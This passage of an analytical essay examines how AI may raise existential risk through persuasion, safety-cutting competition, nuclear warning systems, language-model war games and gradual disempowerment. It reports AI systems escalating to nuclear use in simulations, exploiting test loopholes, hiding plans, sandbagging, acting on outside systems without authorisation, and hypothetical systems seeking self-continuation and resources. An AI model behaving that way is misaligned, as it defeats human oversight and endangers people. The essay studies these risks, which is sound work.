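The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims shifted opinions further whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier research also linked persuasiveness to the use of facts, while studies of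 messages tailored to the individual had conflicting results.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, the average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points some months later, not counting the effect of any chatbot used by the other side. That might matter in a very close vote. The effect could be larger if people talk to chatbots every week, but the experiments didn't test repeated conversations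 on the same subject.

The experiments show that AI can change the opinions and donations of people who have agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to converse with voters. This evidence doesn't show that AI persuasion leads people to stop agreeing on basic facts, or that such disagreement then causes a failed response to some danger. If most people consulted the same accurate chatbot, their beliefs might become more alike. Researchers have also found that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them.

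Everyone relying on a few chatbots would create a different danger. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out that the companies that build chatbots could decide which positions the chatbots will argue for. Those companies would then gain power even if every campaign had equal access. This would strengthen the route through companies in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph, a route they had based on lobbying.

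### Competition that cuts safety work

Testing takes time, and a company that stops to test may lose to one that doesn't. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

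A small model with invented numbers shows how competition can make two sensible companies careless. They compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both hurry, each wins half the time, but if only one hurries, it wins 80 per cent of the time. A careful company adds half a percentage point to the chance of a serious accident, and a hurried one adds 4.5 points. An accident costs each company 500, whoever caused it. One company's expected gain is then:

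| | The other is careful | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 − 5 = 45 | 20 − 25 = −5 |
| It hurries | 80 − 25 = 55 | 50 − 45 = 5 |

A company gains 10 by hurrying, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore hurry, so each expects to make 5 instead of 45, and the chance of an accident is 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If one of them appointed a more cautious director, the chance of an accident would still be 5 per cent, and her company would be losing money.

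Hurrying raises the expected prize by 30 and the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, so the company expects to lose by hurrying if an accident costs it more than 750. Courts and regulators can raise the cost to that level. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that no authority can impose such costs on countries. They quoted Bob Work, a former Pentagon official, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

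The Uber crash is evidence of actual harm, but it involved one death and one company. Competition can also improve safety where customers can judge it, as with airlines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen were most concerned about a race to build AGI, in which skipped safety work would make AI itself more dangerous. Researchers would need to know how much safety work companies drop when a competitor gets close, and how much danger that work would have prevented, to measure this effect.

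### AI as a security factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen left the benefits of AI almost entirely out of their paper, so no arrow in their graph represents a reduction in risk. They did say that AI could help people deal with existential risks, including natural ones. An estimate of AI's net effect would have to include such benefits too.

AI and biotechnology could raise the risk of pandemics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cited AI's success at predicting the shapes of proteins as a reason to worry about new pathogens, but the same ability helps vaccine designers. Cheap DNA synthesis also helps them, because they can start from a sequence sent by email. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, a faster vaccine lowers g, the chance that an outbreak becomes a global catastrophe.

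Using AI to design vaccines may save less time than expected. Designers had candidate Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of getting the virus's sequence, but trials and manufacturing then took most of 2020. If design takes one month and everything else takes ten, an AI that halves the design time brings the vaccine forward by only two weeks. To save more time, AI would have to speed up trials or manufacturing. Vaccine developers also need a regulator's approval, which an attacker does not.

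In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding weaknesses. The security company Palo Alto Networks claims that AI-assisted testing uncovered 75 security issues across more than 130 products (The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*). When a defender finds a weakness first, the manufacturer can offer everyone a fix, but it protects only those who install it. Haigh advised organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't repair or monitor.

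Defenders may also get the best models before most attackers do, if developers restrict access at first. This head start lasts until someone releases an equally capable *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, and UK AISI later found a smaller gap in a comparison with the leading models of February 2026. In July 2026 British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still much worse than the strongest models at attacking networks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A software company can fix a lot in six months, but a hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers will still be exposed when the head start ends.

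## AI in nuclear warning and decision-making

In nuclear warning, AI could be both a risk factor and a security factor. A program that reads radar data might discard a false alarm that would have frightened a president, or it might produce a false alarm itself. The fault trees for mistaken launches show where such programs could make a difference: sensors detect something, officers assess it, advisers propose a response, and a leader decides. Retaliatory weapons also matter, because a government that fears losing them has a reason to decide quickly.

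In the 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment sought to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) drew on expert workshops at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to consider the situation in 2040. They examined two examples, AI that finds and tracks targets and AI that serves as a trusted adviser on whether to escalate. They concluded that even modest technical progress could make nuclear deterrence less stable, but that more accurate intelligence could make it more stable in fortunate circumstances. According to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), they thought AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take apocalyptic risks. Because the paper relies on opinions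 gathered in workshops, it identifies possible effects to look for but does not measure them.

AI has advanced substantially since 2018, but most of the US military's use of it is outside the nuclear forces. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), said that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used AI to support planning and analysis in Iran. AI may therefore first influence a nuclear crisis through reports that nobody considers part of the nuclear system.

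### From the sensor to the president

At the detection stage, AI could compare a suspicious signal with far more records than a radar crew can, including weather, past equipment faults and announced rocket launches. In 1995, software that matched the Norwegian research rocket's track with Norway's announcement of the flight might have ended the Russian scare in seconds. But engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train such software on, so they would have to use simulated attacks. The software might then classify something missing from the simulations as an attack, much as the radar in Greenland misidentified the rising moon as one.

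AI could also make two independent checks depend on each other. Suppose satellites and radar each wrongly indicate an attack in one hour out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same hour about once in a million hours. If the same AI model interprets the data from both, and a tenth of its errors affect both readings, this happens about once in 10,000 hours.

Officers must then judge whether the signal makes sense. AI could search the intelligence for signs expected in a real attack, such as bombers leaving their bases, and report if there are none. But in a crisis it could do harm by turning scattered, doubtful reports into a confident summary. Daryl Kimball warned in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong.

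Faster assessment could give a leader more time to think. If software cut a five-minute assessment to one minute, a president with ten minutes to decide would gain four. Kimball instead expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement. The outcome depends on how governments use the time saved. The Pentagon wants AI for what it calls "decision advantage", which suggests it will use at least some of that time to act sooner.

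Hypersonic missiles also shorten warning, with or without AI. A ballistic warhead follows a high arc through space. A hypersonic glide vehicle can turn in flight and stays much lower, so the curve of the Earth hides it from radar for longer. Based on geometry alone, a radar beside the target could first detect an object at an altitude of 1,000 km when it was about 3,400 km away, but an object at 50 km only when it was about 800 km away. At 6 km a second, that cuts radar warning from about nine minutes to about two. Satellites can still detect the heat of the launch, so these missiles mainly reduce the time available to discover from radar that a satellite warning was false.

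Kimball fears that algorithms advising commanders under pressure will give them menus of options that leave out creative solutions. But because AI does not tire, it might also find a way out of a crisis that exhausted officials had missed. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in using AI for planning and predictive maintenance, and to strengthen human oversight.

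A leader can reject an AI's advice, but *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, may make this less likely. Rivera and colleagues (2024) warned in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that leaders might come to carry out an AI's proposals with minimal deliberation, which would effectively leave the AI in charge. Too little trust is also dangerous, because a leader might ignore a correct report that an alarm is false.

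### Weapons that survive, and weapons that fire themselves

A government can wait out an alarm if it is sure that some of its weapons would survive an attack. Submarines and mobile missiles provide that assurance because they are hard to find. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discussed whether future AI could make the oceans transparent and what that would mean for submarines. Fear that AI could find submarines could raise the risk of nuclear war even if the technology never worked, because a government that believed its submarines were exposed might plan to launch on warning. AI could also reduce that fear if it helped submarines avoid detection.

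AI could also help conventional weapons hit nuclear sites, and the attacked country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Kimball says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. That war ended without a nuclear strike.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called "Dead Hand", because it feared losing its leaders in an attack. If an attack killed them, the system could, under certain conditions, pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. Such a system may make war less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation is assured have less reason to rush a launch decision. It may also launch by mistake when nobody is left to stop it.

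Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, studied the use of automation to make nuclear threats more believable. If a computer will carry out a threat automatically, the other side can't hope that its opponent will back down. They gave more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. In one version people controlled the strike, and in the other an automated system did. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, automation made members of the public over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons. It made MPs about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence.

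Most participants kept their view. The result for MPs is also less certain, because if only about 50 of them read each version, a difference of that size could be due to chance. But even a moderate effect gives a government some reason to automate its threats, or to pretend that it has.

### The crisis example with AI added

The nuclear section's invented example, in which crises fill 2 per cent of the time, can show how AI's good and bad effects combine. Suppose AI halves the number of false alarms that reach leaders but triples the chance that they launch after an alarm in a crisis, because they trust the system and have less time to decide. The chance of a launch after an alarm at other times stays at 1 in 100,000.

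| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching leaders each year | 1 | **0.5** |
| Chance of launch after an alarm in a crisis | 1% | **3%** |
| Mistaken launches a year, in crises | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Mistaken launches a year, at other times | 0.0000098 | 0.0000049 |
| Total risk a year | about 1 in 4,800 | about 1 in 3,300 |

The total rises by 45 per cent even though the number of false alarms halves, so an official who counted only the alarms would mistake the result for a success.

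Any of three differences would reverse the result:

- The chance of launch in a crisis rises to less than about 2.05 times its old value, instead of tripling.
- AI removes more than about two thirds of the false alarms, instead of half.
- Crises fill less than about 0.1 per cent of the time, with or without AI, instead of 2 per cent.

The result also depends on how leaders behave in calm periods. If they launched after 1 alarm in 5,000 then, the same two changes would leave the total risk almost unchanged. Switching the AI off during crises would avoid the increase in the original example, but it would also give up nearly all the benefit, so the risk would fall by only about 2 per cent.

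Leaders could cancel the benefit of fewer false alarms without misjudging the alarms. The odds that an alarm is real are the number of real attacks divided by the number of false alarms, so halving the false alarms doubles the odds. If leaders then became twice as ready to believe each alarm, the number of mistaken launches would stay the same. On this reasoning, only an increase in readiness beyond a doubling reflects undue trust. Real leaders wouldn't adjust so exactly, but a better warning system does give them a reason to act on its warnings.

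The tripling is a guess, as there is no published figure for it. To measure it, researchers would have to give officers the same alarm with and without a machine's assessment, make the assessment wrong in some cases, and count how often the officers followed it. Most of the recent experiments have tested the machines instead of the officers.

### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, some began arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern. It also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national-security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive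 than the experts'.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither player saw the other's choice in advance. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the affected player knew.

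| Highest level reached, share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) weapons or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In the last row, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because the accident rule raised a lower choice both times. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. The second row may also overstate actual use, because the ladder ranks a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use. A model that went straight to the threat would apparently count as having crossed the tactical threshold without firing anything.

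No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action the models took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the opponent yield.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in all of them, compared with 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. The result is consistent with concerns about shorter decision time, but the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of the two. Each model also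 played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a single game changes its overall percentages by seven points.

Jensen and colleagues used many short questions instead of a long game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. In those 76, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all.

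Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. This combined share averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, so the difference isn't necessarily a bias.

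The answers also varied between runs. All five runs of the same escalation question gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek gave nuclear answers 8.3 percentage points more often when told that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic strike was possible, though most models changed little. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

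Payne's models look far more dangerous than Jensen's, partly because Payne counted games that included nuclear use, while Jensen's team counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a model that chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games. The large remaining gap could come from the different models or from the design of the games. Payne's games had winners and losers, and some ended at a deadline, so a model that struck on the last turn never faced the consequences.

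### From a war game to a government

A simulation can show what a particular model recommends in a particular situation, and whether it recommends the same thing when asked again. Consistency matters because a model that recommends a conventional threat the first time and a nuclear threat the second, given an identical question, is a bad adviser. Researchers can also repeat the test thousands of times.

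Jensen and colleagues' test did not include a president, or the generals who might object, allies who might call and diplomats who might ask for another day. The questions offered one option without escalation and four with it, and no way to negotiate conditions or request more information. When the researchers reran a sample with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. A military system with its own instructions and documents may also behave differently from the public models. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and they left it to future research to determine whether the models' tendencies would change anyone's decision.

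These studies therefore give a good reason to test any model before it advises anyone in a crisis, and to distrust any single answer it gives. They don't support the claim that AI would start a nuclear war if a government consulted it.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions.

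On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in an on-the-record press gaggle (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, said it echoed the three Western governments' earlier promise. But the new wording is narrower, because it covers the decision and not the actions that inform it. AI could therefore handle detection, assessment and advice without violating the statement.

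Several governments have since made their own statements. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that people must take "ultimate responsibility". India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. In 2026 reports to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing the president's decisions, and Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role.

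The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept rules from others. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of the command systems as a whole and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. All the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

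The NPT conference ended without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Negotiators had dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command that only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts, InDepthNews reported. In December 2026, 75 states at a conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for full human control, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended (ETV Bharat).

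The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

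Governments also don't agree on what the promise of human control means. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), that they had no shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, so an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would satisfy it.

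Human control is worth having because it rules out a launch by a computer alone, but it wouldn't prevent the increase in the crisis example, where a person orders every mistaken launch. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient. He proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants governments to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which make every false alarm more dangerous.

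## Whether AI is a risk factor, a hazard or both

An AI system that gives a president bad advice does no harm until the president acts on it. Some writers expect that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe without human help, which would make AI a direct hazard. Others think the danger comes mainly from how people use AI and how it affects their institutions. Still others describe catastrophes caused by many small changes together, where it is hard to say which change is the hazard.

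The mechanism and removal tests have no single result for "AI", because the word covers everything from spam filters to hypothetical machines more intelligent than any human. AI has already passed the mechanism test for a single death, since a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody has shown that any existing system could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. AI probably passes the removal test for some smaller harms, such as cyberattacks. For an existential catastrophe, the result depends on long, indirect pathways through war, pandemics and politics.

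### A capable system with the wrong goals

The fear that machines might take control from people is older than computers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through the mathematician Alan Turing, to recent authors such as Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Ord.

The recent argument usually starts from two premises. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many different goals call for the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In an example credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, engineers ask an advanced system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers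 for the job. This harms people, who also need those resources, even though the system has no malice towards them.

These premises show only that a capable system could be dangerous. The argument also requires that developers give the system the wrong goals by mistake, and that the system becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Kasirzadeh pointed out that the argument further assumes the system can reach nearly all of the world's infrastructure and that nothing counteracts its growing influence.

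Experts disagree widely about these later steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviewed the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. According to ASIS International, it found that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about. In February 2026 the report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but it also described growing experimental evidence of deception, including models that exploit loopholes in tests and learn to hide their plans to do so. Later in 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. These disclosures show that systems can exceed their permissions, but they fall far short of showing that nobody could stop them.

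### What a drought can't do

When a council clears the dead wood from a forest, the drought doesn't look for another way to burn the village. A warhead has no aims either. Nuclear and climate analysts do have to consider agents that pursue goals, but those agents are people, such as generals and thieves. With AI, the technology itself can pursue a goal through many steps and act on the world through software tools or machines. (It doesn't need to be conscious for this.)

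Read strictly, the mechanism test misclassifies an AI system that kills by means of another hazard. If an AI system with the wrong goals killed millions of people with an engineered virus, the test would count the AI only as a risk factor for a pandemic, because the virus would be the direct cause of death. But an agent that chooses its means is the hazard, and the means are part of its mechanism, whether the agent is an AI using a virus or a poisoner using poison.

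An AI system's ability to choose its means also makes prevention harder. Suppose a system has time to try only one of three ways to cause a disaster, which have a 10, 9 and 8 per cent chance of success. If defenders completely block the first, the risk falls only to 9 per cent, because the system will use the second. Guards protecting plutonium from thieves face the same problem, but engineers protecting a town from floods don't, because a river doesn't choose its means.

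Measurement is also harder for AI. A rain gauge doesn't affect how much rain falls, but Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Some may perform below their true ability when tested, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than low rain gauge readings are of drought.

### AI as an amplifier

Other writers put more weight on people and institutions. Their main premise is that AI can make a catastrophe more likely even while people remain in control of it. This view underlies the indirect pathways described by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen and the structural risks described by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and it fits the emphasis on social weaknesses in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*.

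None of these papers rules out a direct hazard, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph includes unaligned AGI. On this view, even an AI system that escapes human control is partly a product of bad institutions, because some people rushed to build it and others gave it access to the power grid.

The two positions differ on what could happen in a world at peace, with no terrorists, no race between companies and careful regulators everywhere. If engineers there could still build an unstoppable system with the wrong goals by mistake, AI would be a direct hazard, regardless of what else it amplifies. If they would almost certainly notice the mistake in time, institutions are the better target for reducing risk. Bengio and colleagues called alignment, or making a system's aims match people's intentions, an open scientific problem, so goodwill alone would not be enough. But people there could wait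 to build such a system until someone had solved alignment.

The two positions are therefore compatible. AI could be a direct hazard whose probability depends largely on human conflict, just as the probability of a forest fire depends largely on drought.

### Harm that accumulates

Kasirzadeh contrasted two kinds of existential risk from AI. In the *decisive* kind, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, as in Minsky's example. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

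She illustrated the second with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't cooperate because nobody trusts anybody. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

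An example with invented numbers shows how such damage can accumulate. Suppose a society collapses after a severe shock only if at least three of its five main institutions, such as its courts and banks, are too weak to function. If each institution independently has a 10 per cent chance of being too weak, the chance of collapse after a shock is about 0.9 per cent. Suppose AI then raises each institution's chance to 20 per cent. If five analysts each studied one institution and assumed that the others' chances stayed at 10 per cent, each would find that the chance of collapse rose by about 0.5 percentage points, for a total of 2.4. The actual increase is 4.9 points, because weakening one institution adds more to the risk when the others are weaker too.

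This is a good argument against assessing each kind of AI harm in isolation, which Kasirzadeh called the "risk fragmentation problem". She mainly criticized separating existential risks from social ones. She cited Geoffrey Hinton, who said after leaving Google that his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If social harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, the two sets of concerns overlap.

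One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answered was that past civilisations collapsed without permanent loss to humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gave Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The example supports her claim about how crises spread, but not the claim that a collapse would be irreversible, since nearly every government and economy survived the pandemic.

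The other objection was that nobody can track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh thought this complexity was an advantage, because it would lead researchers to monitor critical thresholds and look for early warning signs. But she left others to propose values for those thresholds, and until someone does, almost any series of bad events could count as evidence that a collapse is approaching.

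### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with no shock and no rebellion by machines. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and consumers exert some influence deliberately, through elections or boycotts. People also have a less obvious influence because companies need workers and states need taxpayers. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

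If AI could do almost all work better and more cheaply, companies and states would no longer depend on people's work. Wages would shrink, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. Students might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change before AI was ready to do those jobs. People could ask the government to protect them, but AI companies would be using their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion.

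Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two degrees of disempowerment. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people control 99 per cent of spending today and AI systems control 1 per cent, and that people's spending grows by 2 per cent a year and AI systems' spending by 20 per cent. After 40 years, people would spend more than twice as much as today, but their share would have fallen to 13 per cent.

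Kulveit and colleagues regarded even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. This is hard to accept on the economic argument alone. Thirteen per cent of a vast economy might buy everything people want, and a country whose citizens still controlled its laws could tax the machines to get some of the rest. The loss is permanent only if people also lose control of the state, and perhaps of their culture, at about the same time. The paper's conclusion therefore depends heavily on its claim that each of these losses would hasten the others.

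The evidence for the economic steps is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cited national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and total employment, but several other studies found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. There are also early signs of dependence on AI. In one clinical study, doctors who had used it for several months became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. These findings are limited evidence about a future in which machines do nearly everything better than people.

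### A slow hazard

One could describe gradual disempowerment as a set of risk factors without a hazard, but that is a contradiction, because a risk factor needs some other source of harm to act on. If people starve because machines have outbid them for farmland, the cause is the displacement itself, with no war or epidemic in between. A hazard can be a process, and it can be slow, like a rising sea that takes a century to cover an island. Gradual disempowerment is a slow hazard in this sense. (In the relative version, the permanent loss of influence would be the catastrophe itself rather than a cause of it.)

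The MISTER scenario is different because it has an initiating event, the attack on the power grids. The distrust and unemployment are ordinary risk factors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of small disruptions until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, but illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their jobs and can't afford to survive. These two kinds of scenario call for different remedies. Stronger defences for power grids might prevent the MISTER catastrophe, but would do nothing for people who had lost their incomes and political influence.

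The distinction between hazards and risk factors still holds in both cases, but it is harder to apply because one technology can supply the background conditions, the trigger and the hazard. It is also hard to find a single part whose removal would prevent the harm. If one company in the *Gradual Disempowerment* scenario switched off its AI, a competitor would take its customers, just as Mackie's gang boss would have replaced Smith and Jones. The removal test is useful only when applied to the whole process, such as the replacement of human labour across an economy.

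### Would people let it happen?

The most direct criticism of both accounts comes from the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he accused them of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He complained that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thought people who saw their jobs and influence disappearing would organise to resist. He borrowed a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, who held that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

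This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allowed for temporary recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues asked directly whether people would notice and stop the process. They answered that those who refuse to adopt AI will lose out to those who adopt it. That is plausible for a single company, but much less so for a large country that can regulate every company within its borders. Such a country might still fear falling behind its rivals. The disagreement depends on whether governments can coordinate, which is also uncertain in arms control.

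Jedlička thought that just expecting very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. The expectation would itself be a risk factor, even if the AI never arrived. He therefore didn't conclude that the future would be safer.

### Counting the same war twice

Suppose a government starts a nuclear war because an AI system wrongly advised it that an attack was coming. A specialist in nuclear war would include this in the risk of war, and a specialist in AI might include it in the risk from AI. Anyone who added their two estimates would count it twice. Invented chances of an existential catastrophe this century show the effect, assuming that only one of the three can happen:

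| Route to the catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| A war in which AI plays no part | 3% |
| A war started on an AI system's advice | 1% |
| An AI system seizes control without a war | 2% |

If the middle row goes under war, war accounts for 4 per cent and AI for 2. If it goes under AI, each accounts for 3. Either way, the sum is the correct 6 per cent. If it goes under both, war accounts for 4 per cent and AI for 3, which sum to 7 because the row is counted twice.

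Yet removing war alone could lower the total by 4 and removing AI alone could lower it by 3, because the two reductions overlap. To estimate the total, one has to list the routes and count each once, whatever its label.

The removal test can also change the figure for AI. If half the governments that acted on the bad advice would have gone to war anyway, removing AI would lower the total by only 2.5 points.

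Whether AI was a risk factor or the hazard also depends on the system's aims. If it gave the advice by mistake, AI was a risk factor and the war was the hazard. If it gave the advice to bring about a war that would serve a goal of its own, AI was the hazard and the war was the means by which it did harm. Investigators might find the same words in the system's records in either case.

### Where official texts draw the line

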